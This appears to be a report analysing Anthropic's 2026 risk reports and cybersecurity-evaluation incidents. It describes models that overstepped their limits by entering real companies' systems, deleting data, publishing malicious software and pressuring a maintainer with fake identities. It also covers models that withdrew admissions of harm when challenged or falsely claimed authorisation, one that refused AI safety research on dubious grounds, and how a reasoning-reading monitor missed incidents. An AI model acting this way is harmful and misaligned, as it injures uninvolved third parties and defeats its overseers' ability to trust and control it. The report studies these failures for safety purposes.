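Anthropic's risk reports connect tests with use in a different way. The 2025 pilot report considers whether Claude Opus 4 might sabotage the organisations that use it. Part of its case is an argument from continuity with earlier models:

1. Earlier models behaved in much the same way in internal tests, in use by employees and in public use. Problems that appeared in public, such as writing code that passes a test without solving the task, had generally appeared in testing too.
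2. Opus 4 is fairly similar to its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 3.7, in design, training and scale.
3. Tests of Opus 4 should therefore predict its behaviour in use about as well as earlier tests did.

The first step relies on monitoring and user reports, so it covers only behaviour that somebody noticed. Anthropic repeats the argument for Claude Opus 4.6 in its February 2026 report, but concedes that this evidence alone can't rule out models that consistently evade detection. It also describes a near-exception, in which the UK AI Security Institute found that the previous model, Opus 4.5, sometimes refused to help with certain AI safety research for dubious reasons. Anthropic's own tests had missed this, but the company learned of it before the public release.

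The second step needs a membership test for models, to decide whether a new one is similar enough for the old report to cover it. Anthropic listed circumstances that would put this in doubt, including:

- a newly fine-tuned model goes into wide use without a new check of its alignment
- its reasoning has improved by at least three months of progress at the early-2025 pace, compared with Opus 4
- it has at least five times as much reinforcement learning as the last covered model, or gains from pretraining worth five times the computing power
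- fewer than 25 technical staff can see what the model does in a setting where sabotage is possible

Anthropic judged that its report covered Opus 4.1, after a lighter round of alignment tests. The report did not cover Sonnet 4.5, which was more capable, or Haiku 4.5. Both models had also become better at recognising tests.

A limit on each step can let large changes build up over several steps. If three successive models each had four times the reinforcement learning of the one before, all three would pass the fivefold condition, but the third would have 64 times as much as the original. The condition on reasoning guards against this because it always compares the new model with Opus 4.

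OpenAI's figures allow a rough check on how continuous models are. The simplest numerical version of continuity is the assumption that no rate will change, and on average it predicted rates about as well as the simulation did. But 11 of the 20 rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, and the rate of lying about tools tripled. Anthropic's argument can still hold despite such changes, because it requires only that tests continue to reveal them. The argument is also about sabotage, which is too rare for anyone to compare rates before and after a release.

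The argument weakens when a new model is a large advance. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026) gives continuity less weight for Claude Mythos Preview because its gain in capability over Opus 4.6 was larger than the gains between earlier releases. It rates the overall risk as very low but higher than for previous models. By August, according to The Next Web, Anthropic had raised its rating of the risk that misalignment causes catastrophic harm from very low to low.

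Deployment Simulation tests the new model directly, so the new model doesn't have to resemble the old one. But the method relies on people using the two models in similar ways. A large advance makes that less likely too, since people may give the new model tasks they never gave the old one.

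## Anthropic's cyber evaluations: a simulation connected to the internet

OpenAI's replays of coding runs couldn't damage live systems, because a language model, rather than those systems, responded to the agent's commands. Security tests usually give a model real tools and real machines to attack, so they are harmless only if the model can't reach anything outside the test. In July 2026 Anthropic discovered that some of its models had entered real organisations' systems during such tests.

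The tests were capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model gets a fictional scenario and has to break into a machine and retrieve secret information, the flag. Anthropic runs them before a release to learn what a model could do for an attacker, so it runs them without the classifiers that block dangerous cyber activity in its products. The safety of outsiders then depends mainly on the assumption that the environment is isolated.

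### Four incidents

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review that began on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a security incident in one of its own tests. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs in which a model could have reached the internet, and disclosed three incidents on 30 July. The prompts had described the environment as a simulation without internet access. A misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the exercises, had left access open without either company knowing. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July hadn't noticed the intrusions.

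Anthropic found a set of transcripts that the review had missed in August, while gathering material for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. The transcripts showed a fourth incident, from January, which Anthropic disclosed in September in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

| Model | What it did | How it treated signs that the system was real |
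|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | Entered a company with nearly the same name as its fictional target, copied user data and deleted some | Recognised that the company was real and assumed that it belonged to the exercise |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed, then entered a security company's database | Explained them away as parts of a simulation |
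| Internal research model | Entered an outside organisation's system while looking for its missing target | Tested whether the internet was real, decided it was a replica, later recognised a real company and stopped |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Entered an outside system and read one person's details | Hardly considered the question, but tried eight times to abandon the task |

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and tests unrelated to security. A first pass flagged 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed them. This search found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity.

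Finding all four incidents again is limited evidence that the wider search is thorough. A search with a 47% chance of catching each incident would still find all four about 5% of the time. Anthropic also knew what these four looked like before it designed the wider search.

### The isolation check

The guarantee that a run would harm nobody outside the exercise covered only runs in an isolated environment. An operator can check for isolation before a run by trying to reach outside addresses from inside the environment. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular had verified the isolation.

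Such a check must include every machine the model might get into. The internal research model reached the internet through the machines it was supposed to attack, which had internet access. A test run only from the model's starting machine might have missed this route.

### The models' own judgement

Once the operators' check failed, the only remaining test of whether the situation was within the guarantee's range was the model's own judgement of where it was. The prompt made that judgement harder by stating that the model had no internet access, since a model that believed this would have to conclude that anything resembling the internet was simulated. Early in its run, Mythos 5 reasoned that publishing the software on the real internet would be "NOT okay", and then concluded that the internet was simulated. One of its reasons was that the systems gave the year as 2026, which was the correct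 year.

Even an honest mistake about the probabilities would not justify Mythos 5's decision to proceed. At one point, Anthropic paused the transcript and asked the model how likely it was that its target was a real third party. It answered 5%. When the researchers asked why it was proceeding, it lowered the figure to between 1% and 2%, or less. By the same rule as for a car at a flooded road, if attacking an uninvolved company is 100 times as bad as abandoning an exercise, the model should stop at any probability above 1%.

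The exchange was typical. After admitting some chance of real harm in an answer, Mythos 5 withdrew the admission in 56% of cases when challenged and stopped or scaled back its actions in only 7%.

### How Anthropic's account changed

In July Anthropic called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure" than to a failure of alignment. Its models had acted on false information, arguably reasonably. Anthropic was also somewhat encouraged that the internal research model, the newest of the three, had stopped when it recognised a real company, but warned that three incidents were not a controlled comparison.

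By 31 August, Anthropic was describing a failure of operational security and two alignment problems, though it still presented the alignment problems as preliminary findings. In its firmer September assessment, Anthropic identified biased reasoning, meaning selective reading of evidence to justify carrying on, and recklessness, meaning pursuit of the task even when this could cause harm. It conceded that it had made overly strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude said it believed. It still held that isolation would have prevented the incidents, and it found no sign that any model had pursued a goal beyond its assigned task.

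Repeated runs made the encouraging detail from July less reassuring. Researchers restarted the research model's run many times from the point where it had recognised the company, and it stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of these repeats. Anthropic is unsure whether the original outcome was lucky or whether the model was likely to stop eventually because each new action gave it another chance to reconsider.

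### Showing the evidence to fresh copies

One experiment behind the new account tested whether Mythos 5 could recognise the evidence. The researchers showed each tool output from the incident to a separate copy of the model, without the earlier context. The copies judged 79% of the outputs to be signs of a real system. In its written reasoning during the original run, the model had clearly done so for about 1%, described 72% as part of the simulation, and not addressed the question for the remaining 27%. The internal research model showed a smaller gap, 66% against 31%, while it was deliberating about whether the internet was real.

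The gap doesn't prove bias by itself. The copies were asked a direct question and weren't shown the prompt's claim that there was no internet access. A model that assigned that claim a high probability could reasonably discount one realistic output. Suppose a simulation is 99% probable given the prompt, and each output is four times as likely on the real internet as in a simulation. After one output, the probability that the system is real is only 4%, but after five independent outputs it is 91%.

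Real outputs aren't independent evidence, since a good imitation would get many details right at once. But Mythos 5 took almost 1,900 actions, and as the evidence grew, it acknowledged a possible real-world impact less often. Shortly after it settled on its plan, it did so in up to about 88% of its answers to follow-up questions. By the time it published the software, that share was close to zero. It also acknowledged possible harm about twice as often (27% against 13%) when the researchers described its answer as a private note that the operators wouldn't read. Anthropic also used tools that interpret a model's internal activity and found weak hints of doubts that the written reasoning left out, but it considers those results inconclusive on their own.

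### Changing the evidence in the transcript

If Mythos 5 acted because it believed the internet was simulated, evidence that it was real should have made the model more cautious. To test this, the researchers edited the transcript at two points, adding signs that the systems were real or signs that they were fake, and let the model continue.

When the model was about to commit to its plan, signs of reality raised the share of runs in which its output mentioned that the target might be real from about 11% to 88%. It then acted outside the exercise in about 45% of runs, with or without these signs. At the earlier point, it did so in 74% to 89% of runs, and the signs again had no clear effect. The model stopped using its original route only when told explicitly that the system was live on the public internet, and even then it looked for a simulated way to publish the software in 22% of runs.

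For Opus 4.7, which already knew that its target was real, the researchers varied the evidence about permission as well:

| Change to the transcript | Runs in which Opus 4.7 acted on the real company's system |
|---|---|
| None | 69% |
| A record showing that the company had existed for years | 67% |
| A notice on the company's system that access was not permitted | 23% |
| A message from the operator forbidding access | 0% |

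With the notice, nearly all of the remaining actions only read data. When asked whether it had authorisation, Opus 4.7 answered yes 75% of the time. When the researchers asked who had given the authorisation and whether it covered a real company's live system, the model acknowledged every time that it did not. The exercise covered only systems whose owners had agreed to take part, and a real company's system can be reachable without the company's agreement. "Is this real?" was therefore the wrong question for deciding whether this incident fell within the exercise.

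The edited transcripts in these experiments still contain the model's earlier actions, which may make it more likely to continue. Another model simulated the later tool responses, and language models graded most of the results. For these reasons, Anthropic is more confident in the differences between conditions than in any single rate.

Anthropic did not find a single cause in Mythos 5's training. One plausible factor is that many training environments are simulations, so a model that assumes it is in one will usually be right. In about 0.025% of its reinforcement learning episodes, Mythos 5 correctly assumed it was in a simulation and used this to excuse reckless or dishonest acts. Anthropic had also left out some early training environments that reward a model for accepting that a task is blocked, partly because they seemed to make it lazy. It now considers this a mistake. In a later experiment,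 a version trained with more of these environments had a median biased-reasoning score of 2 on a scale from 1 to 10 (lower is better), compared with 4 for the released model.

### A monitor that read the model's reasoning

Anthropic replayed the incidents through a monitor that checks transcripts after the fact for sabotage and extreme recklessness. The monitor flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when the transcripts included the model's reasoning, and Anthropic judged that it would probably have missed the incident. It flagged about 50% when the researchers removed the reasoning and left the messages, commands and results.

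The monitor was meant to be a second line of defence, but it relied on the model's own description of its surroundings, so it shared a false assumption with the first. Ariane 5's backup unit similarly ran the same software as the active one.

Always removing the reasoning would create a different gap. The monitor would have flagged the internal research model's incident, but probably only because the model's reasoning described the harm. The monitor did not flag the commands and results alone. An operator would do better to run the monitor both with and without the reasoning and investigate when either version raises an alarm.

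Anthropic's cyber classifiers would have blocked the first three incidents, but they react to the instructions for the exercise, before the model does anything. Evaluators turn the classifiers off because they would otherwise block the test itself.

### Newer models in simulated versions of the incidents

To see whether newer models would behave better, Anthropic built simulated exercises that could be solved only by going outside the permitted scope. A second set of tasks, from ordinary software work, could be completed only by crossing a sandbox boundary. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) built its own test after a similar incident. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports how often models in 100 simulated scenarios tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider.

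| Model | Severely harmful action (Anthropic) | Attempt to leave the sandbox (Anthropic) | Attempt to deliver malicious code (AISI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% | 8% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% | 60% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% | 0.3% |

The first and last columns differ partly because Anthropic counted any severely harmful action, such as faking an identity, while AISI's figure covers only the final stage of one kind of attack. Mythos 5 was by far the worst of the four in both tests.

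Anthropic warns against taking its rates literally. The program that ran the exercises was designed to provoke bad behaviour, and nobody knows how often models face an impossible task and unclear permission in real work. In every harmful run, the model had described its surroundings, or at least the people in them, as fake. This time it was right, so we can't tell from these runs whether it would also have called a real system fake.

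That problem could make newer models look worse than they are, but evaluation awareness could make them look better. Mythos 5 considered that it might be in an alignment test in only 2% of AISI's runs, while the newer Anthropic models did so much more often. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't say how much of the improvement comes from better alignment and how much from recognising tests more often.

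### One supplier or one model?

All four incidents happened in exercises from the same supplier. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* concludes that the problem lies in the supply chain for evaluations, not in four separate failures by models. The common supplier explains why internet access was open in all four cases, but not what the models did with it. The incident at AISI is a useful comparison because internet access there was deliberate.

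According to AISI's *Incident Report*, seven models attempted a security exercise in a total of 122 runs, and agents took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations in 10 of them. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and used fake identities to press the maintainer to approve it, but the maintainer refused. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) attributes nine of the 10 runs to Mythos 5, which had 43 runs in total. GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for the other one, out of 35 runs, and the remaining five models took no such action in their combined 44 runs.

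The models had the same kind of access but behaved very differently, which is fairly strong evidence that behavior depends on the model as well as the environment. The nine runs aren't independent, however, because one agent left public notes and accounts that later agents found and used.

Järviniemi and colleagues also tested Mythos 5's reasoning about this incident. They condensed the transcript into a summary, added up to 16 facts indicating that the maintainer was a real outsider, and let the model continue. With about four facts added, the model said more often than not, when asked, that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. Even with all 16, it continued the attack in every run. Its explanations contained many invalid arguments, such as treating the maintainer's use of AI coding tools as proof that the maintainer was an AI, and every invalid argument favoured the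 conclusion that the situation was a simulation. We would expect careless reasoning to produce errors in both directions, so this is some of the best evidence that the reasoning was biased.

AISI shared findings with Anthropic during its work, and METR is meant to provide a more independent check. METR's agreement with Anthropic gives it access to transcripts and staff for an initial eight weeks. It does not seem to have published findings on the incidents by early December 2026. METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assesses a different document and is based only on that document.

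### Testing the new rules against the incidents

In August Anthropic asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to adopt a set of rules that Anthropic also follows. The incidents can be used to test four of these rules.

**Verifying isolation before every evaluation** would have prevented all four of Anthropic's incidents, provided that the check covered every machine in the exercise. The check also takes little time compared with runs that lasted between 10 and 34 hours. It would not have helped AISI, which had deliberately opened the internet connection so that agents could download tools. For such tests, AISI is building finer controls on what an agent can reach. AISI (2026) now holds that an environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

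**Operators can state the scope as an instruction.** Anthropic's example is to replace "You do not have internet access" with "You should not access the internet". A misconfiguration can make the first sentence false, and the model may then explain the contradiction by concluding that the internet is simulated. The second sentence holds under any configuration. An instruction of this kind stopped Opus 4.7 completely. With Mythos 5, a reminder of the scope stopped the run 90% of the time when it was the last thing the model had read, but only 40% after three more turns. In AISI's experiment, Mythos 5 continued the attack in 3 of 25 runs even though its summary contained a section telling it not to. An instruction at the start might work better than these late reminders, because it could keep the model from forming the plan. But it would be hundreds of actions old by the time it mattered, so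 operators should probably repeat it.

**The operator needs to confirm that the task is solvable.** Models that can't reach their target tend to look for another way. A check at the start would have missed this problem in two of the four incidents. The internal research model's target shut down automatically after 24 hours, in the middle of the run, and the early Opus 4.6 made its own target unreachable by mistake. So the operator needs to keep checking that the target is available and end the run when it isn't. At AISI, faulty prompts led some agents to think that no permitted solution existed, but others went out of scope even with the right instructions.

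The monitor could be given the scope of the exercise as a list of permitted systems. It could then compare each connection with the list, without having to determine whether the internet is real. This would address the failure in Mythos 5's case, where the monitor relied on the model's account. It should also help with runs that look like normal exercises. Another Anthropic classifier, which checks each action before an agent takes it, would have blocked only 7% of the internal research model's actions, perhaps because its instructions allowed intended parts of such challenges. When the internet is open, the list also has to specify permitted actions, because the site from which an agent may download a tool can also be the site where it contacts a stranger.

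Anthropic's published rules don't include a way for the model to give up, although its experiments suggest that one would help. The early Opus 4.6 tried to end its task when the target disappeared, but the command had no effect because of a fault in Anthropic's software. Researchers gave the internal research model a working command for ending an impossible task without penalty and restarted it from the point where it found that its target was gone. It used the command within four turns in every run.
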